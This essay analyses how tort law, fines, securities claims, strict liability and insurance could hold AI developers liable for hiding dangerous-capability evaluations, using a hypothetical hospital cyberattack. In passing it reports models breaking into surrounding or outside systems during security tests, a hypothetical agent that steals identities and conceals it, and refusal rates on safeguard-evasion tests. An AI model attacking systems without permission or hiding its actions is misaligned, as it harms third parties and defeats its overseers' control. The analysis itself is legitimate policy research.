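OpenAI's experience with Astra in 2026 is an unusually good comparison because the same model produced first an ambiguous finding and then a clear one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model crosses it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them given only a general goal.

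OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and planned tests with government agencies. On 1 September, 25 days after publication, it announced that Astra had crossed the threshold.

A developer that hid the September finding would face a serious risk of liability. Its own policy required stronger safeguards, so the hospital could argue that the developer would have had to add them even without an order. Suppose there was a 0.9 probability that it would have done so if the regulator did not act. The probability that either the regulator or the developer would have acted before release would be 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.9) = 0.97. If the developer's own safeguards worked as well as ordered ones, the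 overall probability would be 0.97 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.58, and the hospital would win.

Hiding the August finding would leave the developer with a better but incomplete defence, because developers have often acted on ambiguous results. OpenAI treated a GPT-5 model as highly capable in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it was. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, but applies the safeguards for that level of capability anyway. A developer that follows this practice cannot plausibly claim that a sensible official would have ignored an ambiguous result.

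A developer can act on a finding and still release the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that the model had crossed the threshold. In the hospital example, an honest report might similarly have led to a release with stronger safeguards. The hospital would then have to show that those safeguards would have stopped the criminals.

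Test scores for safeguards can mislead a court because criminals can try again after a refusal. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give criminals a 59% chance of at least one success. The real figure could be much lower, because Astra has other layers of protection and repeated attempts might get an account banned. It could also be higher if the criminals learned from each failure.

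Thresholds can also be unclear, and developers can change them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its November model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but complained that it was unclear what score would have crossed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two of its thresholds, including that one. A court should use the threshold that applied when the developer got the result. If a company raised a threshold shortly after a model crossed it, the hospital would want to know why.

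### The risks that made the concealment wrongful

Even if the hospital proves but-for causation, it must show that its loss falls within the scope of the developer's liability. The *risk rule* in Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) limits liability to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (reproduced in Reynolds and Scales, 2010).

The Restatement illustrates the rule with a hunter who hands a loaded gun to a child. If the child shoots someone, the hunter is liable. If the child drops the gun on a toe and breaks it, the hunter is not liable, even though the injury would not have happened if the hunter had kept the gun. Handing over the gun was careless because it could fire, and an unloaded gun would have broken the toe just as easily.

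Many courts ask instead whether the harm was foreseeable. In Paroline v. United States (2014), quoted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, the Supreme Court mentioned both tests and said the proximate cause requirement excludes consequences so remote from the wrong that they are better described as "mere fortuity". The two tests usually give the same answer, since conduct is negligent only because of risks that a reasonable person would foresee. But the risk rule is more precise where a harm is foreseeable for a reason unrelated to the conduct's negligence, such as the chance that a child will drop something heavy.

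Two American railway cases show the difference. In Hines v. Garrett (Virginia, 1921), a train carried an 18-year-old woman past her station, and the conductor told her to walk back through an area known to be dangerous. Two men raped her on the way. The court held that their crimes did not excuse the railway. In Central of Georgia Railway v. Price (1898), a train also carried a passenger past her station. She spent the night at a hotel, where a lamp exploded and burned her, and the railway was not liable. Neither woman would have been hurt if her train had stopped at her station, but only the danger of the walk back was a reason to stop there.

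Foreseeability also matters elsewhere in a negligence case. Zipursky (2009) notes that the Restatement deals with it under duty, breach and proximate cause. The hidden finding shows what the developer could foresee, so it can help the hospital at several stages, though an ambiguous finding helps less at each.

### Criminals and customers

The developer's most obvious argument is that criminals, not the company, attacked the hospital. Under section 19 of the Restatement, however, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably allows someone else's misconduct. Under section 34, the risk rule applies when another person's independent act also causes the harm. If concealing the finding was dangerous because criminals could use the model to attack hospitals, such an attack does not end the developer's liability.

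English law reached a similar result in Home Office v Dorset Yacht (1970). Young offenders escaped from their supervisors at night and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because this was the very kind of damage the supervisors should have expected if they were careless. But the supervisors had custody of the offenders, whereas a developer has much less control over its users. It can at least close their accounts if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has released the weights.

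The criminals' guilt may still affect how much the developer pays. Some American states would divide responsibility between the developer and the criminals, who will probably never be caught. Under the Restatement, however, a defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate wrongdoing must also pay the wrongdoer's share. States differ on this rule, which could change what the developer owes by most of the $100 million.

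Suppose a software company downloaded an open-weight model, stripped out its refusals and sold access to the criminals. That company would be a better target for blame. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove. A developer that releases one should therefore expect someone to remove its safeguards, especially if the hidden finding was about how easily this could be done.

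Product cases only partly support the hospital. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design. But the manufacturer of the meat grinder in Liriano was partly liable for failing to warn. By analogy, a customer's changes to the model might defeat the hospital's claim that it was badly designed, but not a claim that the developer hid how dangerous it would be without its safeguards.

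The developer would have a stronger defence if the business had known about the finding and removed the safeguards anyway. In that case, an honest report might not have changed the business's behaviour, and the hospital would have to argue that the report would have led the regulator to keep the weights from the public.

### A model that acts without instruction

Suppose instead that no criminal was involved and the model attacked the hospital while carrying out an innocent task. A model is not a legal person, so a court would probably treat its behaviour as that of the developer's product, not as the act of an independent wrongdoer. The risk rule still applies, and the result may depend on what the finding was about.

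If the developer hid evidence that the model tended to break into systems without permission, the attack was the danger it concealed. OpenAI tested for this tendency after its models hacked Hugging Face. It gave models very hard security tasks with tempting shortcuts. Without the safeguards used in normal service, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. A developer that hid a 56% result could hardly argue that a later break-in was unforeseeable.

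If the developer hid only evidence of the model's skills, it could argue that the danger was criminal misuse, not unauthorised actions by the model. This argument is weak. OpenAI's own policy for Astra requires protection against both, because the skills that make a model useful to criminals also make its unauthorised actions more harmful. A court could reasonably see both as risks of the same capability.

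Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people cannot be expected to predict harmful AI behaviour, so responsibility should depend heavily on what developers knew and how carefully they tested. Rane cites the Tesla Autopilot verdict, in which a jury did not accept that the driver should take the blame. But that jury still put two thirds of the responsibility on the driver, so a developer that blames the user may save a lot of money even if it loses the case.

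### A regulator that was told something and did nothing

Suppose the developer wrote one vague sentence in its report, stating that it "could not fully exclude" cyber risks, and the regulator never asked what that meant. The developer would argue that the regulator's failure to follow up was the real cause of the attack.

American law generally rejects this argument. Under the earlier Restatement (Second), a third person's failure to prevent a harm does not normally excuse whoever created the danger, unless responsibility for preventing it has passed to that third person. A vague sentence does little to pass on responsibility, because officials cannot take charge of a danger that nobody has described to them. If the developer had reported the complete finding and the regulator had approved the release, the developer would have a much better case, and it would have concealed nothing.

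The regulator's silence hurts the hospital's case more as evidence of what would have happened after full disclosure, because officials who ignored a hint might also have ignored a full report. The hospital can answer that vague wording is meant to avoid attention, and that Boeing's employees similarly kept misleading the FAA after the first crash.

Some evidence suggests that governments respond to fuller information. Before launching its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI told the US government what the models could do. The government asked the company to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and it agreed. This was a request rather than an order, and it came from the federal government, not from an office that receives reports under the state laws. A company willing to hide a test result might also refuse an informal request. Still, a judge who doubted that officials ever act on such information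 would have to consider this example.

### A hidden biological finding and a cyberattack

Now suppose the developer's tests showed that the model could help people make biological weapons, and the developer left that result out. The developer had no worrying results about cyberattacks. Criminals then used the model to attack the hospital's network, and the hospital lost $100 million.

But-for causation may be easier to prove here than in the original example. A regulator might well react more strongly to biological weapons, so suppose there is a 0.9 probability that it would have delayed the release. If there is a 0.8 probability that the delay would have lasted past the date of the attack, and a 0.75 probability that the criminals would have found no substitute, the probability that disclosure would have prevented the attack is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54. The hospital passes the but-for test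 because a delay would have kept all of the model's abilities from the criminals, not only the biological ones.

The risk rule would probably still defeat the claim. The omission was wrongful because it exposed people to biological weapons, but the hospital suffered a cyberattack. The attack is connected to the hidden result only in that disclosure would have delayed the release, as disclosure of many other facts could have. If the developer had concealed a fire hazard that would have closed its offices for two months, disclosing it would also have prevented the attack, but fire inspections are not meant to protect hospitals from cyberattacks.

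Lord Hoffmann gave a similar example in a 1996 English case. A mountaineer asks a doctor about a bad knee, and the doctor carelessly says it is fit for climbing. The mountaineer goes on an expedition and suffers an injury unrelated to the knee. The doctor is not liable, even though the mountaineer would have stayed at home if given correct advice. Hoffmann suggested asking whether the harm would still have happened if the false information had been true. English courts now treat this question as a check on the result rather than as the rule itself.

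The check works well on the two AI cases. In the original example, the report implied that the model could not carry out most of an attack on a hospital. If that had been true, this attack would probably have failed, so the loss is within the scope of liability. In the biological case, the report implied that the model could not help make weapons. If that had been true, the criminals could still have attacked the hospital, so the loss is outside the scope of liability. Proportional damages for a lost chance would not help, because the objection concerns the kind of harm, not its probability.

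The hospital's best reply is to describe the risk more broadly. California's SB 53 covers biological weapons and some cyberattacks under the single heading of catastrophic risk, so the hospital could argue that the law is meant to prevent dangerous models from doing serious harm of any kind. The developer would answer that the statute lists these dangers separately. Khan v Meadows, in which the doctor did not have to pay for the child's autism, also favours the developer. If a court accepted a description as broad as "harm from AI", the risk rule would exclude almost nothing.

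The hospital should therefore find out how the testers got the biological result. If they used a trick that defeated the model's safeguards generally, the finding revealed a weakness that cyber criminals could also exploit. An attack that used the same trick would fall within the hidden risk, even if the testers had asked only about biology.

Developers can restrict a model's biological and cyber capabilities separately, which may also weaken the hospital's case on but-for causation. Anthropic, for example, releases the same underlying model in versions with different biological and cyber restrictions. A regulator that learned of a biological danger might have allowed the release with a better biological filter, which would not have stopped the attack. If officials who acted would have chosen a delay only 40% of the time, the probability that disclosure would have prevented the attack would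 fall from 0.54 to 0.22, and the hospital's claim would fail before the court reached the risk rule.

Deliberate concealment might widen the developer's liability. Under section 33 of the Restatement, people who cause harm intentionally or recklessly are liable for a broader range of harms than people who are careless. But an executive who deliberately hid a test result may not have intended to hurt anyone. The hospital would need evidence that the company knew it was exposing people to serious danger and went ahead anyway. Even then, a court might refuse to connect a warning about biological weapons to an attack on a computer network.

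## Penalties and strict liability that need less proof of causation

Most of the hospital's difficulties come from having to prove that one omission from a report caused one loss. Legislatures can avoid much of this problem by punishing concealment whether or not it hurt anyone. Some scholars would also make developers pay for the harm their models cause, regardless of what a regulator would have decided.

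### Fines and false-statement crimes

Lying to the US government can be a crime even if the lie changes nothing. Under the U.S. Code's *Statements or entries generally*, anyone who knowingly and willfully falsifies or conceals a material fact in a matter within federal jurisdiction faces, in most cases, up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove that the fact was material, but not that there was harm.

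Materiality requires less than causation. In Kungys v. United States (1988), the government tried to revoke the citizenship of Juozas Kungys, who had lied about his date and place of birth when he applied for it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a falsehood is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence" the official decision. It added that the result should hardly depend on whether the truth had a 51% chance of triggering an investigation and a 51% chance of then exposing something, or only 30% for each, which gives a combined chance of 9%. The hospital's 0.42, which is too low for damages, would be more than enough for materiality.

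The materiality test still excludes some lies. In his lead opinion, Justice Scalia found Kungys's lie immaterial because nobody had shown that the true date and place would have led officials to anything relevant to their decision. The citizenship statute also required that Kungys had "procured" citizenship by the lie, a requirement closer to causation. The general false-statement law has no such requirement. In United States v. Chen (2003), an applicant for an immigration benefit argued that the government had to prove it would have refused the application if it had known the truth. The Ninth Circuit answered that the Supreme Court had already rejected this "but for" analysis.

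Congress can even drop the requirement that a false statement be material. In *US v Wells* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that lying to a federally insured bank can be a crime when the lie is not material. A similar rule for AI safety reports would be easy to enforce, but it would also make it a crime for employees to knowingly misstate something trivial.

The federal crime would often not apply to the developer in the hospital example, because a report filed only with California or the European Commission is not normally a federal matter. It would cover a false answer to federal testers, but silence is harder to prosecute. In United States v. Safavian (2008), a federal appeals court overturned concealment convictions because the defendant had no clear legal duty to volunteer the information.

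Fines under the state acts and the EU's AI Act also require no proof of harm. An authority can therefore fine a developer before anyone attacks a hospital, with little more evidence than the test result and the report that omitted it. Cruise paid its fine for a false accident report on a similar basis.

But a fine does not compensate the hospital. If prosecutors ask a federal court to order restitution, proof of causation becomes necessary again, because the hospital would have to meet the same definition of a victim as the Boeing families did.

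*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a crime modelled on a British law that makes a large company guilty if it fails to prevent certain frauds committed for its benefit. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions, which would be hard for a developer that had hidden a warning about hospitals. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction should carry. Prosecutors would not have to prove what a regulator would have done, but they would still have to connect the harm to the model.

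### Claims by investors

A developer's shareholders may have an easier case than the hospital. Federal securities law lets investors recover losses caused by deliberate or reckless deception about a material fact. If the shares trade on an efficient market, a court can presume that investors relied on the deception, because the market price reflected it.

A fact is material here if a reasonable investor would have thought it important. In Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had received reports that users were losing their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they could still be material. An AI developer therefore could not keep a worrying test result from investors merely because it was inconclusive.

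Investors must also prove *loss causation*, which connects the deception to a fall in the share price. In Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo (2005), investors said Dura had misled them about the chances of federal approval for an asthma device. The Supreme Court held that paying too much for shares is not itself a loss, because the buyer might sell before the truth comes out. Some courts let investors prove loss causation by showing that the hidden risk came to pass and lowered the price.

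Suppose the developer told investors that its model had passed all its cyber tests. The attack then reveals the danger, and the shares fall from $100 to $88. Economists would compare the fall with movements in the market and in the shares of similar companies. If they attribute $4 to a general decline in technology shares and $2 to an unrelated product delay, the remaining $6 is the loss from the hidden risk. Investors who bought 50 million shares during the deception and still held them could claim $300 million, three times what the hospital lost. They would not have to show what the regulator would have done, and they could use the actual fall in the share price as evidence.

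Complete silence would probably defeat this claim too. In Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the main rule against misleading statements, although a half-truth does. The bigger objection is that the company's current shareholders bear the cost of compensating people who bought earlier, many investors belong to both groups, and the hospital gets nothing.

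The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act without proving that investors lost money. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX after the crashes.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage it causes, even if they took every reasonable precaution. American law applies this *strict liability* to activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous however careful people are. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat the development of frontier AI the same way.

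Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove fault, so it would not need evidence of what regulators would have done if the developer had acted properly. Because the claim does not depend on a careless act, the court would compare the hospital's loss with what would have happened without the dangerous activity itself, which here is the model's release. In the example, there is a 0.75 chance that the criminals would then have found no substitute, so the hospital would win. It would still have to prove that the criminals used this model, and it would lose if rivals' models were good enough to bring that chance below one half.

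Weil's main complaint about negligence law is that courts ask narrow questions. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk it imposed on pedestrians. Weil expects them to ask likewise whether an AI company ran the usual tests, even though those tests may not be good enough.

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this underestimates negligence. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could likewise find that releasing a model was careless because nobody knew how to make it safe. Weil also argues that a victim of poor testing will struggle to prove that better testing would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require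 less proof of causation when carelessness is clear. However, those cases rarely depended on what an official would have decided.

Ramakrishnan's strongest objection to strict liability concerns disasters that would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the company loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer release improves its chance of persuading a jury that it was careful. The objection matters less for a $100 million attack, because a large developer can afford the damages.

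Strict liability could also encourage developers to make their models harder to trace. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of how criminals used it, but one that publishes the weights usually can't. Ramakrishnan points out that the causation requirement therefore rewards the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, a jury can at least count that choice against the developer.

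Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, supports strict liability after OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems, but concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered activities that threaten injury and property damage, not financial loss or stolen data. This limit is a more immediate problem for the hospital because much of its loss is revenue.

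A narrower bill in Rhode Island, SB 358, would not help the hospital either, because the criminals who attacked it intended what happened. The bill would make the developer liable if an AI system's conduct would be a tort for a human and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, after which the agent steals people's identities and hides what it has done.

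Under strict liability, honest and dishonest developers owe the same compensation, so concealment is not punished. But concealment becomes less useful, because a company that must pay for an attack anyway has a reason to act on a dangerous result. Victims, however, would have less reason to search for hidden results if they could win without them. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped prompt car recalls by uncovering dangerous defects, although he expects the prospect of punitive damages to keep lawyers searching.

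### Punitive damages for near misses

A developer bankrupted by a catastrophe can't compensate the victims. Weil therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages earlier, when a developer's model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. These damages would reflect the risk of the larger disaster. If an attack on one hospital showed that the model could have disabled hundreds, the developer would also pay for part of that risk.

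How well the method works depends on how often near misses happen. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages should be about $1 billion for each near miss, which a large company could pay. If there are only ten, they would have to be $100 billion each, which would bankrupt many developers. Weil accepts that liability would then do little to prevent the worst outcomes, and that an approval system like the FDA's might be necessary.

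Existing law is also an obstacle. Weil's summary of the idea, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, explains that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and that courts have not based them on disasters that never happened. Recklessness should be easiest to show in concealment cases, because a developer that hid a warning about hospitals knew of the danger. The second limit is more serious. The Supreme Court has considered the harm a defendant's scheme could have done to the plaintiff, but it held in Philip Morris v. Williams (2007) that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, and most of the people at risk in a near miss would be outside it.

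The proposal also has the court estimate the size and probability of a disaster instead of predicting what officials would have done. Both tasks are speculative, but estimating the disaster may be easier, since engineers can study how far an attack would have spread and the hidden test result is itself evidence of the danger.

There is little evidence that punitive damages make companies safer. Viscusi (1998) compared American states that allowed punitive damages with the few that did not, and found no clear difference in measures such as chemical accidents. Other scholars dispute the comparison, partly because companies that operate nationally face punitive damages in other states even if their home state does not allow them.

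### Compulsory insurance and conditional immunity

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance before releasing a model, with more cover for more dangerous models. Because the insurer would have its own money at stake, it would probably ask for test results that a regulator with a small staff might never request. If a developer hides a result from the insurer, a material misrepresentation can let the insurer cancel the policy, and some states don't require it to show that the hidden fact caused the loss. A statute would have to stop insurers from using this right against victims, as compulsory motor insurance laws often do, or the developer's lie would leave the hospital with nobody to pay it.

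Insurance cannot replace liability, though. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* that if developers never have to pay victims, they have nothing to insure and premiums stop reflecting the danger. If the hospital cannot prove causation, the insurer has as little reason as the developer to worry about concealment.

Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, would offer developers protection from lawsuits instead. Under his proposal, a government commission would license private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers about once a year. Developers that chose to join and met the standards would be immune from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball would not protect a developer whose model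 escaped during testing and harmed people on its own.

Under this scheme, an honest developer would owe the hospital nothing, but one that hid the finding from its auditor would lose its immunity. If one deception removed immunity for every claim about the model, concealment could cost the developer far more than a fine. But the hospital would gain little, because it would only regain the right to bring an ordinary lawsuit, in which it would still have to prove causation.

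Weil and Arnold consider such immunity risky when it requires only transparency and outside checks. A developer could comply, disclose an alarming result and release the model anyway, and it would have much less reason to take precautions that the standards do not mention. Ball's proposal leaves room for weakening or removing the protection after a very large disaster, such as one causing $500 million in property damage. The hospital's loss would be too small to reach such a threshold.

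Another option is a no-fault fund, which would pay people harmed by AI agents without deciding who was to blame (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). The fund could pay the hospital quickly, but it would not discourage concealment unless it charged dishonest developers more.

### When concealment pays

Suppose a developer cares only about money and gains *G* by concealing a finding, which someone discovers with probability *p*. A fine *F* makes concealment unprofitable if *pF* is greater than *G*. The developer pays damages *D* only if the victim also proves causation, which has probability *q*, so damages make concealment unprofitable if *pqD* is greater than *G*.

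Suppose the developer gains $50 million by avoiding a delay. Research on other industries gives a rough guide to *p*. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2024), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimated that only about a third of frauds at large American companies come to light. The table is based on three assumptions: *p* is one third, authorities always impose the maximum fine, and the attacks are certain to happen.

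| Penalty | Amount | Expected cost to the developer | More than $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California fine, one violation | $1 million | $0.3 million | No |
| New York or Illinois fine, later violation | $3 million | $1 million | No |
| EU fine, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $200 million | Yes |
| Damages to one hospital, *q* = 0.1 | $100 million | $3.3 million | No |
| Damages to one hospital, *q* = 1 | $100 million | $33 million | No |
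| Damages to five hospitals, *q* = 0.1 | $500 million | $17 million | No |
| Damages to five hospitals, *q* = 0.5 | $500 million | $83 million | Yes |

The American fines are far too small. California would have to count 150 separate violations before its maximum penalties offset the gain from concealment. The European fine is large enough for a company of this size, but would be too small for one with a turnover below $5 billion. Even for this company, if the probability of discovery were 5% instead of one third, the expected cost of the $600 million fine would fall to $30 million, and concealment would be profitable again.

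Making causation easier to prove has a large effect when many victims can sue. With five hospitals, concealment becomes unprofitable once *q* exceeds 0.3, but with only one, it remains profitable even if causation is certain, because the developer will probably never be caught. A developer deciding whether to conceal also doesn't know whether an attack will happen. If it puts the chance at 10%, the $83 million in the last row falls to $8.3 million, while the expected fines stay the same.

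Punitive damages could in principle make up for the losses that developers don't pay for. If a third of victims find out and a tenth of those prove causation, a developer pays for one loss in thirty, so each award would have to be thirty times the loss. But the Supreme Court said in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional.

Prison is hard to include in this calculation because a company can treat a fine as a business expense, but an executive who signs a false report must serve any prison sentence personally. A developer whose concealment is discovered also loses reputation and customers, and for some developers these losses may exceed any amount in the table.

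### The incentive not to test

A developer can avoid any penalty for concealing a known finding by never learning about the danger. Ramakrishnan notes that this problem is familiar from toxic chemicals, where a test can give victims evidence of causation and also show that the company knew of the risk. Wagner's 1997 article *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* discusses it. The problem may be worse in AI because developers employ many of the people best able to discover what their models can do.

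Suppose a test costs $5 million and has a 20% chance of producing a result that would force a $50 million delay. An honest developer expects testing to cost $15 million, including the possible delay. If the law punishes only the concealment of existing results, a developer can avoid both this cost and the penalty by not testing. A heavier fine for concealment does not change that, and it gives a developer that would otherwise have tested and hidden a bad result more reason not to test.

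The most direct way to stop developers from avoiding tests is to require them. Companies cannot sell a new drug in the United States without giving the FDA trial results, so skipping the trials keeps the drug off the market. The EU's AI Act already requires evaluation of the most capable models. If developers must list the tests they ran, a missing test is also easier to detect than a hidden result. With a 90% chance of detection, a fine of about $17 million would be enough to get the developer in this example to run the test. A developer could still run a weak test on purpose, so the duty has to cover the quality of tests.

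Courts can also hold developers liable for what they should have known. The 1932 tugboat case that Kierans and colleagues discuss involved this kind of ignorance, because the crew would have heard a storm forecast on a working radio. But causation is harder to prove when a developer never ran a test than when it concealed the result, because nobody knows what the test would have found.

Ramakrishnan suggests that when a victim wins an ordinary tort claim, a legislature could add damages on top of the compensation if the developer had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harmful incident. It could also add damages if the developer had not hired competent, independent evaluators, and make directors personally liable after a catastrophe. The victim would not have to prove that the missing investigation would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan still doubts that any change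 to liability can fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant, and concludes that independent parties need legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

Protecting people who report problems can make those problems easier to detect. Aviation has long offered this protection for honest mistakes. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA's reporting system within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The system has collected more than a million reports. A similar rule for AI could reduce penalties for developers that promptly disclose a bad evaluation result, as long as it did not excuse releasing the model without a fix.

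Employees who report concealment need protection from their own companies. Stein and Harris note in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (2025) that SB 53 took up the whistleblower protections in the vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 does not offer whistleblowers a share of the fines, though a share might lead more of them to come forward. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds they studied in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. But if rewards raised the probability of discovery from one third to one half, the fine needed to offset a $50 million gain would fall from $150 million to $100 million.
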